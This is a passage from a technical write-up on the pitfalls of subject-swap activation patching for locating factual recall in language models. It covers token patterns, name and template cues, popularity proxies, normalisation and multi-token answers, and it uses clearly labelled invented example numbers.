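It is also unclear how fully the activation at a name's last token represents the whole name. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tried to regenerate whole names from this activation in Phi-2. It succeeded for 93% of names with context but only 64% without it, and the paper concludes that models don't generally store the entire name there. If so, a patch at "Tower" could leave information about the landmark being replaced at the earlier tokens, where later layers can still use it.

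### Where the patching curve has to start

Some consequences for subject swaps don't depend on whether names behave like split words. They follow from which input vectors differ.

In the prompts "Brooklyn Bridge is in the city of" and "Tower Bridge is in the city of", the vector at "Bridge" is the same before the first layer, so patching it there has a normalised effect of exactly 0. The effect stays at 0 until attention has moved some of the difference from the first token to the second. In Busigin and Pinter's split words, copying the residual stream at the last token after layer 1 closed 83% of the gap in GPT-J and 2% in GPT-2 XL. A similar contrast in the bridge pair would make recall appear to begin much later in GPT-2 XL, although the difference would come from how quickly each model combines the name's tokens.

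With a single-token subject, by contrast, only the input vector at the subject differs, so copying it restores the whole clean prompt and the effect is exactly 1. This early-layer identity effect is not evidence of where the model stores facts.

"Mount Etna" and "Mount Fuji" have the same problem even though each name has two tokens, because they differ only in the last one. More generally, the effect starts at 1 whenever the patch covers every position that differs.

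Patching at later layers has less effect because the following tokens have already received more information from the old subject. For these pairs, a high value in layer 3 shows mainly that little information has moved from the subject to the rest of the prompt by that layer. The layer at which the curve drops is more informative than its height at the start.

Patching the output of a single block does not guarantee a score of 1, because the old subject's embedding remains in the residual stream. But at a single-token subject, the first MLP block's output depends only on that token and the words before it, which are the same in both prompts. That output is largely another encoding of the name, so a large effect from patching it is also weak evidence that the block stores the fact.

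If both tokens differ, the starting value is neither 0 nor 1. Copying the input vector for "Tower" from "Eiffel Tower" into the last position of "Brooklyn Bridge" makes the model process "Brooklyn Tower". The model might associate that name with New York, with Paris a little more than before, or with neither, and you can't know which in advance.

### What happens when the pairs are mixed

An average over pairs with different patterns can have a shape that reflects the mixture. Here are invented normalised effects for patching the residual stream at the last subject token:

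| Patch before layer | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last token shared | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Only last token differs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Average, half of each | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Average, one fifth with last token shared | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Both rows are averages for the same model. The average with half of each rises steadily to layer 10, as if the model were gradually building up knowledge about the landmark, while the other average is almost flat over the same layers.

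Many mountain names start with "Mount" and many bridge names end with "Bridge", while two athletes seldom have a name in common. A study that compares relations could easily mistake the effect of these shared words for a difference between how a model recalls geography and how it recalls sport.

### Recording which positions differ

Comparing the two tokenised prompts position by position shows where they differ, and the result should be saved with each pair. If 1 marks a difference, "Brooklyn Bridge" and "Tower Bridge" have the pattern 10, "Mount Etna" and "Mount Fuji" have 01, and a pair of single-token names has 1. The comparison should use token IDs, because two words that look alike can have different tokens. Tokens that appear in both names at different positions, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" and "Tower Bridge", are also worth recording, because the pattern doesn't show them.

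Results should then be reported separately by pattern. A name with n tokens has 2ⁿ − 1 possible patterns, which is 3 for two tokens but 15 for four, so a small dataset can't support a separate analysis for each. Three groups cover the main cases:

- only the last token differs, which includes single-token subjects, and the curve at that token starts at 1
- the last token is shared, and the curve starts at 0
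- the last token and at least one other token differ, and the starting value varies

Name length should remain a separate variable within these groups, given how much the third token delayed detokenization.

Garg and Beck label positions in the same way for their corrupted prompts. At each layer, they then run two patches, one on all the differing positions and one on all the others. In a subject swap, the first patch must have an effect of exactly 1 before the first layer and the second must have an effect of 0, so these values are a convenient check on the code. The layers in which the first effect falls and the second rises show where the difference moves out of its original tokens.

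A same-answer control should have the same pattern as the swap it accompanies. For the swap "Tower Bridge" and "Brooklyn Bridge", the control could be "Tower Bridge" and "Chelsea Bridge", which are both in London. If the control were the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, a difference between swap and control could come from the word "Bridge", which only the swap pair shares.

### Checking the subject span

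All of this assumes that the experimenter has marked the right tokens as the subject. Even in a correctly marked name, the decisive token may not be the last one. It isn't in "Windows Media Player", although in a very similar prompt about "NTFS", the MLP outputs at the last letter are decisive. In another of Meng and colleagues' cases, the model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died depended mostly on the title "Madame". They also found a prompt in which no part of the name seemed to matter much, and the model apparently relied on the word "performing" in the template to predict that the subject played the piano.

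Another problem is that natural sentences often mention the subject more than once. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) study how models represent relations, using sentences in which annotators have marked a subject and an object. One sentence begins with "Jörmungandr", gives the alternative names "Midgard Serpent" and "World Serpent", and then names the creature's parents. The marked subject is "World Serpent", so replacing only that name would leave two others from which the model could identify the creature.

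Another sentence starts with "She" and describes a woman as the wife of Jackie Shroff and the mother of Tiger Shroff. The marked subject is Jackie Shroff, with Tiger Shroff as his child. But "mother of" describes the woman, so if the marked name were swapped, the answer would still depend largely on her.

Popovič and Färber don't report how often such mismatches occur, but they found that simple classifiers could identify the relation about 90% of the time from what attention heads added at the position just before the object. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifiers could use only what came from the last token of the first-mentioned name, which was the marked subject in this experiment. The drop shows that reading a single marked token misses much of what the model uses. It can't be used to estimate how many spans are wrong, because some of it is expected when the words that express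 the relation are elsewhere in the sentence.

Short templates with one mention of the subject avoid most of these problems. It is still sensible to patch every position in the name, and the token just after it, on individual pairs before averaging. If the largest effect often falls outside the last subject token, the study should report how often, and should not present its results at that token as a map of where the model recalls the fact. For a name like "Mitsubishi Electric", where the first word is decisive, patching "Electric" may have little effect even if the model recalls the city.

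## Popular subjects and answers the name gives away

Two names can have the same number of tokens and differ at the same positions, while only one of them gives away its answer. A model that continues "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have memorised a fact about Lindgren, or it may be relying on a Swedish-sounding name. The usual recall check doesn't distinguish these cases because it only tests whether the answer is correct.

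Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, built a set of test cases called PrISM to separate fact recall from heuristics and guesswork. When they traced each kind of case separately, the well-known peak in the middle layers appeared clearly only for facts the model had probably memorised.

### Four kinds of prediction

PrISM sorts a model's predictions into four scenarios:

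- generic text, where the model continues an ordinary sentence and no fact is at stake
- guesswork, where it gives an answer of the right type but changes it when the wording changes
- heuristic recall, where it gives a stable answer that a cue in the name or template could explain
- exact recall, where it gives a stable, correct answer about a fairly popular subject, with no detectable cue

A prediction has the right type if it is, for example, a place name after "was born in". It counts as confident if it is among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt, and as guesswork if it is among them for only one. To tell exact recall from heuristic recall, Saynova and colleagues look for cues and use Wikipedia page views for 2019 to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact. They set the threshold at a popularity score of 1,000.

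For exact recall, they took subjects above that line from LAMA, a collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, and for guesswork they took LAMA subjects below it. For heuristic recall they used invented names, because a model can't have memorised facts about people who don't exist. GPT-2 XL predicted that "Serok Nuvrome" was a citizen of Ukraine, apparently because of the name. For "Balo Windhair" it predicted Canada, which the template favours even when the subject is only "he" or "she". The generic examples are the openings of Wikipedia sentences whose next word is neither capitalised nor a number.

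Here are the numbers of examples, with the number of distinct facts in brackets:

| Model | Exact recall | Heuristic recall | Guesswork | Generic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,322 (191) | 8,352 (1,868) | 3,282 (3,181) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5,481 (580) | 8,414 (1,960) | 2,917 (2,846) | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,995 (601) | 9,224 (2,062) | 2,822 (2,220) | 1,000 |

GPT-2 XL's 1,322 examples of exact recall come from 191 facts, each worded about seven ways, so they provide much less independent evidence than 1,322 separate facts would.

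### How much of CounterFact is recall?

Saynova and colleagues also inspected the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, the same set Geva and colleagues used. They found a possible cue to the answer in 510 of them: 335 had a template that favours the answer, 155 had a revealing personal name, and 20 had both. Separately, 365 prompts had subjects with popularity scores below 1,000, and they consider these subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the facts.

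These groups overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the problem. The full breakdown, with some cells filled in by subtraction, is:

| | Score below 1,000 | Score above 1,000 | No score | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible cue | 172 | 338 | 0 | 510 |
| No cue detected | 193 | 478 | 28 | 699 |
| Total | 365 | 816 | 28 | 1,209 |

That leaves 478 prompts, or 40%, as candidates for exact recall. The true number could be higher, because a revealing name doesn't prove that the model relied on it. GPT-2 XL may well recall where a famous Swede was born. The number could also be lower, because the filters miss some cues, and because CounterFact has only one prompt of this kind per fact, so guesses can't be detected by comparing different wordings.

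Names are especially likely to give away the answer when the fact is about a person. The name filter flagged 175 of the 205 prompts it could check, or 85% (the paper gives 92.5%, which doesn't match its counts). One flagged prompt is "Giuseppe Angeli, who has a citizenship of", which the model completes with "Italy".

Some of the other cues to the answer come from text that GPT-2 XL added to the templates when Meng and colleagues collected the prompts, as in "professionally plays the sport of ice". Adding noise to the subject made the answer more likely in 22 of the prompts, 18 of which the template filter had flagged. Eight prompts contain "not", as in "The language used by Louis Bonaparte is not the language of the". The model's answer "French" counts as correct there, although it makes the sentence false.

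### Tracing each scenario separately

Saynova and colleagues then repeated the noise-based tracing of Meng and colleagues and the attention-blocking of Geva and colleagues on each scenario. They traced 1,000 examples per scenario and divided each effect by the probability that the noise had removed. The percentages below are approximate falls in the probability of GPT-2 XL's prediction after blocking attention from the final position:

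| Scenario | Where restoring MLP outputs matters | Blocking the subject | Blocking the rest of the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact recall | Last subject token, middle layers | 80% | 15% to 45% |
| Heuristic recall | No decisive position | Little or no fall | 20% |
| Guesswork | Last prompt token, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | Last prompt token, late layers | 7% | 50% |

Geva and colleagues had reported falls of up to 60% for the subject and 35% to 45% for the rest of the prompt. Both figures are within or near the range between the figures for exact recall and guesswork, as would be expected from an average over the two.

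Saynova and colleagues also averaged over a mixed sample of 330 cases of exact recall, 340 of heuristic recall and 330 of guesswork. The average map again had the mid-layer peak at the last subject token, although two thirds of the sample consisted of cases that don't clearly show this peak on their own. They don't claim that the 2022 map averaged over such a mixture, but their experiment shows that a peak in an average is weak evidence about the individual facts behind it.

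The maps differ enough that a small neural network could identify the scenario from an example's tracing results 72% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It is less clear that recall explains the difference, because exact recall uses well-known real names while heuristic recall uses invented ones that the model has never seen, and the model may also put these names together differently. The maps also vary with the model's confidence. The last prompt token had larger effects for the lowest-probability predictions in each scenario than for the highest-probability ones, which the main maps use.

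The filters also miss some cues, as Saynova and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-2 XL gave another 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which no filter detected a cue, and memory can't explain these. More than half involved invented towns in "is the capital of" prompts, where the sound of the name may suggest a country but the name filter doesn't apply. The datasets also include only templates with the subject at or near the start.

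A useful follow-up would repeat the comparison with real subjects of similar popularity, some with names that give away the answer and some without, and would swap subjects instead of adding noise.

### When the name changes along with the birthplace

Suppose we swap Astrid Lindgren for the novelist Han Kang in "was born in". This changes the birthplace from Sweden to South Korea, but it also changes a Swedish-sounding name to a Korean-sounding one. A model that stored no facts about either author could still answer both prompts correctly by guessing from the names, and patching the last subject token could still turn one answer into the other. The experimenter would then have found where the model processes the origin of a name.

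The usual selection procedure does not prevent this. The name cue pushes the two runs towards different answers, which widens the gap in logit difference, so an experimenter who selects pairs with a large gap will tend to select names that give away the answer.

The best way to separate the cue from the fact is to find people whose names point to the wrong answer. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, give the example of Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT, an early language model that fills in masked words, gave his native language as Italian. It correctly answered "French" for Jean Marais, whose first name is typically French. With the Italian actor Marcello Mastroianni as a third subject, we can build these pairs:

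| Pair | Does the name cue change? | Does the answer change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jean Marais and Marcello Mastroianni | Yes | Yes |
| Daniel Ceccaldi and Marcello Mastroianni | Hardly | Yes |
| Jean Marais and Daniel Ceccaldi | Yes | No |

If patching a site works for the first pair but not for the second, the site probably carries the cue more than the fact. The third pair is a control in which both subjects have the same correct answer, so a difference in correct answers can't explain an effect on "French" against "Italian". These comparisons require a model that recalls that Ceccaldi spoke French, which BERT did not do. Mastroianni is also much more famous than the other two, so a real study would need subjects better matched in fame.

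Such people are rare, but the experimenter can also copy the activation from an invented Italian-sounding name into the Jean Marais prompt. If "Italian" rises as much as it does with Mastroianni's activation, the name alone is enough to produce the effect. A smaller rise is harder to interpret, because the model may process an unfamiliar name less well.

### Filtering out revealing names

Poerner and colleagues used two filters to remove facts from LAMA whose answers could be guessed from the subject's name. The string filter deletes a fact if the answer appears inside the subject's name, ignoring capitalization, as "Apple" does in "Apple Watch". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The name filter uses BERT to complete "[X] is a common name in the following language:" for each part of a person's name. It deletes the fact if the correct answer is among the top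 three completions for either part. This removed 58% of the facts about native languages, and a similar prompt about countries removed 56% of those about nationality.

After both filters, the share of facts that the smaller BERT model answered correctly fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version that replaces the name with a vector learned from Wikipedia, so the model has no access to the name's spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. The deleted facts were therefore easier mainly for a model that had access to the spelling.

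For left-to-right models, Saynova and colleagues put the subject's name into similar questions about cities and countries and check the top ten completions. This filter is strict and may not be suitable for famous people. A model could complete "Astrid Lindgren is a common name in the following country:" with "Sweden" because it recalls facts about the author. Asking about "Astrid" and "Lindgren" separately reduces the problem, though a rare surname may still trigger recall of facts about the most famous person who has it.

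For a subject swap, what matters is how strongly each name favours one of the two answers over the other. We can measure this with a logit difference after the name question:

name cue = logit(French) − logit(Italian)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cue is 4 for Marais, −3 for Ceccaldi and −5 for Mastroianni. Swapping Marais for Mastroianni changes the cue by 9, while swapping Ceccaldi for Mastroianni changes it by only 2, so the second pair is much better matched. A filter on individual facts would have removed Mastroianni anyway. An experimenter can instead set a tolerance for the difference within a pair, as for popularity.

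The string filter should check both names for both answers. For example, London Bridge was moved to Lake Havasu City, Arizona. If that bridge is paired with a landmark in London, its name contains the other subject's answer. Substring matching misses related forms, such as "Mexican" in a name when the answer is "Mexico".

Some relations are poor choices. If more than half of the facts about nationality fail the name filter, the remaining ones will be few and unusual. It is harder to guess from someone's name which sport they play or which film they directed. Landmark names can also hint at the answer. "Kinkakuji Temple" in PairedFacts sounds Japanese, which narrows the answer to cities in Japan. Saynova and colleagues had no filter for names like this.

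### Answers the template favours

A template can favour an answer whatever the subject is. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) masked the subject and recorded what the larger BERT model predicted from the template alone. For more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated above 0.6 with those for prompts that included the subject.

They also built a dataset with LAMA's relations in which every answer to a relation is equally common. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5%. The five most common correct answers for a relation covered only 8% of the new prompts on average, but BERT's five most frequent predictions still covered 52%. Much of BERT's apparent knowledge had come from templates that happened to bias it toward LAMA's most common answers.

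Models newer and larger than BERT also seem to rely on the template, though current ones should do so less. The cues that Saynova and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL's correct answers came mostly from templates, and even Llama 2 13B gave thousands of confident answers about invented subjects.

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) gives a simple measure of template bias. The experimenter replaces the subject with meaningless tokens and computes the entropy H of the probabilities over the candidate answers:

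bias = 1 − H / H_max

H_max is the entropy when all candidates are equally likely, so the bias ranges from 0 in that case to 1 when one candidate has all the probability. For example, if four cities have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the bias is 0.32.

Template bias can let a fact the model hasn't learned pass the recall check, even though both prompts in a subject swap have the same template. If the template adds a constant to the logit difference, though, that constant cancels out of the normalised patching effect.

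Suppose a template favours "London" over "Oslo" by 3 logits. The clean subject is in London, but the model has no information about it, so the clean logit difference is 3. The model has learned that the other subject is in Oslo, which contributes −7 and gives a swapped logit difference of −4. Copying the clean subject's activation into the swapped run removes the information about Oslo and returns the logit difference to 3. The normalised effect is 1, a perfect score for restoring the answer, even though the copied activation contains no information about London.

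Running the template with a neutral subject such as "The building" would show that the clean subject contributes nothing, because the logit difference would be about 3, the same as in the clean run. A usable pair needs one subject that raises the logit difference above the neutral value and one that lowers it below that value.

### What popularity measures

Researchers match on popularity because they can rarely count how often a subject appeared in a model's training data. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, showed that monthly Wikipedia page views are a useful substitute. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions over 16 relations, and tested ten models. The logarithm of a subject's page views correlated with correct answers at about 0.4 for the largest GPT-3 model and about 0.1 for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. On the 4,000 least popular questions,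 even the GPT-3 model answered only 19% correctly.

The link between popularity and accuracy varied widely by relation. For film directors, accuracy rose clearly with popularity. For countries, it was high regardless of popularity, which Mallen and colleagues attribute to clues in the subjects' names. High accuracy on obscure subjects may therefore mean the answers are easy to guess.

Page views measure interest in the subject, but a famous building's architect may rarely be mentioned. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) instead counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. As this count rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM model rose from 25% to more than 55%. The number of documents about the subject also predicted accuracy overall, but not when the subject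 and answer appeared together fewer than five times.

To test whether these documents cause a model to know the answer, Kandpal and colleagues chose a set of questions, removed every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer, and trained a new 4.8-billion-parameter model. On questions that originally had many such documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full data. The document count is rough, however, because in a sample of 300 documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

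The number of times the subject and answer appear together is a better count for matching than the number of times the subject appears at all. The count needn't come from the model's own training data, which is often secret, because Kandpal and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between these joint counts across five public text collections.

### Where the proxies fail

Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared page views with actual counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models. They took the 200 rarest and 200 most frequent entities from samples of each of five types. The average rank correlations were:

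| Group | Page views and training count | OLMo-3.1-32B's comparisons and training count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Frequent | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Rare | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The first row overstates how well page views work, because it leaves out the middle and the two extremes are easy to tell apart. Matching requires distinguishing between subjects of similar popularity, and page views are much worse at that. Among rare places the correlation was −0.02, so two obscure landmarks with equal page views may have very different counts. Among frequent places it was 0.70, which is more useful.

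The last column is a ranking made by repeatedly asking the model which of two entities is more popular. It follows the training counts slightly better than page views do and needs no access to the training data, so it is a reasonable second check for an experimenter who can't get those counts. Page view counts should also stop at the model's training cutoff, because later news can make a subject popular but isn't in the training data.

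Counting a subject's mentions is hard even with open data. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) gives the example of the Buffalo Bills, a football team that an article may call "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team". Searching for the full name misses many mentions, while searching for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*'s tests, the precision of string searches fell as low as 27%. The paper's index, which links each mention to a specific entity, stayed above 97%, but it covers only English Wikipedia and the paper's own models, which have up to 1 billion parameters and were trained on that text.

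The number of facts an entity has in Wikidata is a particularly poor substitute for counts in training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a log-scale correlation of only 0.29 between these numbers and counts in Dolma, an open training dataset.

Popularity can also be a cue to the answer. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.62 between the number of times a country appears in OLMo's training data and its area, again on log scales. A model asked which of two countries is larger can often succeed by naming the one it has seen more often. Matching subjects on popularity removes that cue from a swap, but it doesn't correct for how common the individual tokens of a name are, which needs a separate test.

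### A famous subject paired with an obscure one

Suppose that a famous landmark has a logit difference of 6 in the clean run. With an equally famous partner, the swapped run has −6 and the gap is 12. With an obscure partner that the model only just places in the right city, the swapped run has −1 and the gap is 7. The normalised patching effect divides by this gap, so the same rise in logit difference looks larger with the obscure partner:

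| Patched layer | Rise in LD | Effect with famous partner | Effect with obscure partner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 15 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Every value in the last column is 12/7, or about 1.7, times the one beside it. The map looks stronger, but its peak stays at layer 15 and the layers keep the same proportions. So within one pair, the denominator can't change where recall appears to happen. Reversing the pair doesn't correct the scale, because the gap in logit difference is the same in both directions.

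The location can shift when pairs with different patterns go into one average. Here is another invented case, in which the pair with the obscure partner also has a later peak:

| Pair | Gap | Rise at layer 15 | Rise at layer 25 | Effect at layer 15 | Effect at layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both famous | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Famous and obscure | 7 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
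| Average | | 3.5 | 3.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The average rise is largest at layer 15, but the average normalised effect is largest at layer 25, even though both columns describe the same model. Averaging normalised effects weights each pair's rises by 1/gap, so a pair with a gap of 0.5 gets 24 times the weight of one with a gap of 12. If all the pairs had maps of the same shape, this weighting wouldn't change which layer has the largest average.

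Saynova and colleagues saw a similar difference in real data, using noise and probabilities. Exact recall cases dominated the unnormalised average of their mixed sample, and the peak at the last subject token was weaker after normalisation.

Normalising gives every fact similar weight, while averaging the raw rises gives more weight to facts the model recalls well, and neither average is the correct one. Matching on popularity should make the gaps more alike and bring the two averages closer together, but the experimenter can check the gaps directly and exclude pairs where the gap is close to zero. It also helps to divide the total rise by the total gap, which here gives 0.37 at layer 15 and 0.34 at layer 25. If this ratio differs from the average of the normalised effects, the pairs have different maps and belong in separate groups.

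This concerns only the arithmetic. A model may also process obscure names differently, for example by recognising them at a later layer, which would change the rises themselves.

### Neurons for popular entities

One recent study suggests why popularity could affect where recall appears. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single MLP neurons that respond to one entity, such as Barack Obama, across many prompts. They measured each neuron at the last token of the name, standardised its activation against generic prompts, and ranked the neurons by

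score = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

which rewards a strong and steady response. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of the entities.

They then multiplied the neuron's activation by a negative number to see whether the model lost access to facts about its entity. It did so selectively for 131 of 200 entities. For the reverse test, they replaced the name with "X", gave "X" the average activation of many entities, and set only the chosen neuron to its value for the missing entity. On 109 questions the model could answer with the real name, the correct answer reached the top five 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron.

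The evidence is much weaker outside the Qwen family. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 40 neurons each passed the first test and only five of those passed the second. Yona and colleagues also chose the intervention strength separately for each entity, which they say may make the results look better than they are.

All 200 entities are popular ones from PopQA, so we don't know whether an obscure landmark has a neuron like this. If it doesn't, the activations for a famous landmark might carry a strong early signal that those for an obscure one lack. Swapping the two would then show a difference in how the model recognises names, as well as any difference in the city it recalls. Repeating the search on entities across PopQA's range of page views would test this.

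The entities also weren't matched on their names. In Qwen2.5-7B, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, and so do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the measurement is taken at that word, so the neuron may respond partly to the word itself. However, most misspellings of Obama's name and several foreign-language forms of "Paris" led to the same neurons as the originals, which is evidence against a purely word-based explanation. Swapping Madrid and Atlético de Madrid in a question that has a different answer for each would show how much of the difference between them this neuron carries.

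## Overlapping, unequal and multi-token answers

Two subjects that match in token length, popularity and name cues can still make a poor pair because of their answers. The logit difference compares two answer tokens, so it works best when the tokens are different, about equally likely before the model reads the subject, and each the only correct answer for its subject.

### Answers that start with the same token

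"New York" and "New Delhi" share the first token "New". If the experimenter scores only the first token of each answer, pairing a landmark in New York with one in New Delhi gives a logit difference of 0 in every run, and the normalised patching effect is 0/0. Code that adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid an error will output 0 at every layer and position, which would wrongly suggest that the model doesn't recall the city at any of them. Scoring by probability doesn't help, because both runs predict "New".

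A few pairs whose answers share a first token can distort an average of unnormalised effects, because each contributes zero. If 3 pairs out of 10 share a first token and the other 7 have an average rise of 4 logits at layer 15, the overall average is 2.8. The average falls by the same 30% at every layer, so the peak stays at the same layer, but a relation with many of these pairs will seem to have weaker recall than one with few.

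In some relations, nearly all the answers share their first token with other answers. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that under LLaMA's tokenizer, the birth years of US presidents all have the same first token, "1", and their election years have only two, "1" and "2". The paper also warns that first-token scoring can count wrong answers as correct. For example, a model that would have continued with "New Orleans" passes the recall check when the correct answer is "New York".

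A model can still represent two answers differently when they share a first token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tested 37 pairs of concepts with the same first token in each of two large models. A direction built from the first token necessarily gave both concepts in a pair the same score, but a method that reads whole concepts from hidden states could tell them apart.

The simplest fix is to exclude these pairs, which loses some facts and rules out relations like birth years. Another is to add the shared token to both prompts, so that they end in "is in the city of New", and compare "York" with "Delhi". Suppose this gives a clean logit difference of 6 and a swapped one of −1. A patch that brings the difference to 2.5 then scores 0.5, as it would for any other pair. But "New" already excludes most cities, so the model has less to recall, and "York" may have an advantage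 because it follows "New" so often.

The experimenter can also score whole answers by adding up the log probabilities of their tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose that in the patched run "New" has a probability of 0.9, followed by "York" with 0.60 or "Delhi" with 0.05:

log(0.9 × 0.60) − log(0.9 × 0.05) = log 12 ≈ 2.5

When both answers start with "New", its probability cancels, so scoring the whole answer gives the same number as scoring the second token. Whole-answer scoring is more useful for answers of different lengths, such as "Paris" and "New Delhi". But it needs a separate run for each answer, and longer answers tend to score lower because their scores are products of more probabilities.

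Both fixes also move the position to patch at the end of the prompt from "of" to "New". The model predicts "York" at the position of "New", so copying the last layer's state at "of" no longer restores the answer.

### When one answer is the default

Suppose that a template favours "London" over "Oslo" by 3 logits whatever the subject, and that each subject adds 4 logits in favour of its own city. The logit difference (London minus Oslo) is then 7 for the London landmark and −1 for the Oslo one. Here is what three patches of different strengths do in each direction, with probabilities computed as if these were the only two cities:

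| Share of the gap in LD that the patch closes | Rise in P(London), London activation into Oslo run | Rise in P(Oslo), Oslo activation into London run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

If we measure effects by probability, recall appears spread over all three sites in the first direction and concentrated at the strongest site in the second. The normalised effect in logit difference is the same in both directions.

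Defaults can still affect results measured by logit difference, because a patch that only erases the subject moves the run towards the default. Suppose the default is still 3, but the London subject adds only 1 and the Oslo subject subtracts 7. The two runs have logit differences of 4 and −4, which looks balanced. A patch that erases the subject leaves a difference of 3 in either run, so it scores 7/8 = 0.88 in the Oslo run and 1/8 = 0.13 in the London run. The average of the two directions is 0.5, as it would be for any default. The imbalance is therefore visible only if the experimenter reports the directions separately.

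*Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!* (2024) measures the default by replacing the subject with a mask token or "N/A", or by deleting it, but a placeholder can introduce its own bias. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example from a task where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaced both the question and the sentence, the model was biased towards "yes", probably because the two texts matched. Using random words instead of "N/A" also failed on this task.

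For landmarks, it seems safer to average the logit difference over several neutral subjects, such as "The building", "The monument" and real landmarks in cities other than London and Oslo. If the differences are 2.6, 3.1 and 3.3, the default is about 3, but values of −1, 2 and 8 are too spread out to give a usable estimate.

The default answer depends on the template's wording as well as the relation. In *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, the answer "science" had an average probability of 8.3% across one relation's templates, but 52.8% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". Changing the template can therefore make an unusable pair usable. The default answer alone is rarely enough to pass the recall check. In *UniArk* (2024), the top prediction with the subject masked was correct for about 5% of LAMA's facts.

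Even when each pair is run both ways, one popular city can appear in many more pairs than the others. Capping how often each answer appears prevents this. For example, pairing each of four cities with every other gives six pairs, and each city appears in three of them. Where there is a choice, pairs with a neutral logit difference near zero are preferable.

It also helps to report results separately according to whether the default answer is the clean one or the swapped one. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) similarly handles a bias towards "yes" or "no" by calculating accuracy separately for questions with each correct answer and reporting the lower figure, because a model that nearly always gives the same reply can still have a high average.

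### Boosts to every answer of the right type

Part of a model's logit for "Paris" may not depend on the subject "Eiffel Tower". In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined how Pythia-2.8b answers 106 handwritten prompts covering ten relations. They multiplied each attention head's output at the final position by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits the head directly raises. They then split each head's contribution by the tokens it attended to.

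Subject heads get at least ten times as much support for the correct answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. For relation heads, the ratio is reversed. Mixed heads draw on both. Relation heads raise the logits of many answers that fit the relation, such as cities, without favouring the correct one. The MLP blocks at the final position have much the same effect. The correct answer gets the highest logit because these general boosts add to the specific boosts from the subject.

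Relation heads favour some cities over others, and this preference hardly changes with the subject, so they could be one source of a template's default answer. Patching the top few relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which is expected if their output is the same for every subject. In a subject swap, heads whose output is the same for both subjects have no effect on any metric. Preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

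The choice of metric matters when the boost differs between the two runs. For example, the clean subject might be a well-known landmark that makes the model expect a city, while the swapped one is obscure enough that it expects "the" instead. Suppose a patch raises every city by 4 logits:

| | Logit before | Logit after | Probability before | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 12 | 16 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
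| "Rome" | 13 | 17 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| "the" | 15 | 15 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

The boost raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, so the difference between them stays at −1. Both probabilities rise sixfold, so the increase for "Paris" alone could be mistaken for recall.

A boost to every answer of one type cancels in the logit difference only if both answers are of that type. Lu and colleagues give the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia", which already appears in the prompt, as the true answer and "Milan" as the false one. A component that raises the logit of every US state would increase the difference as much as one that recalls where the road is. Subject swaps largely avoid this problem because both answers fit the same relation.

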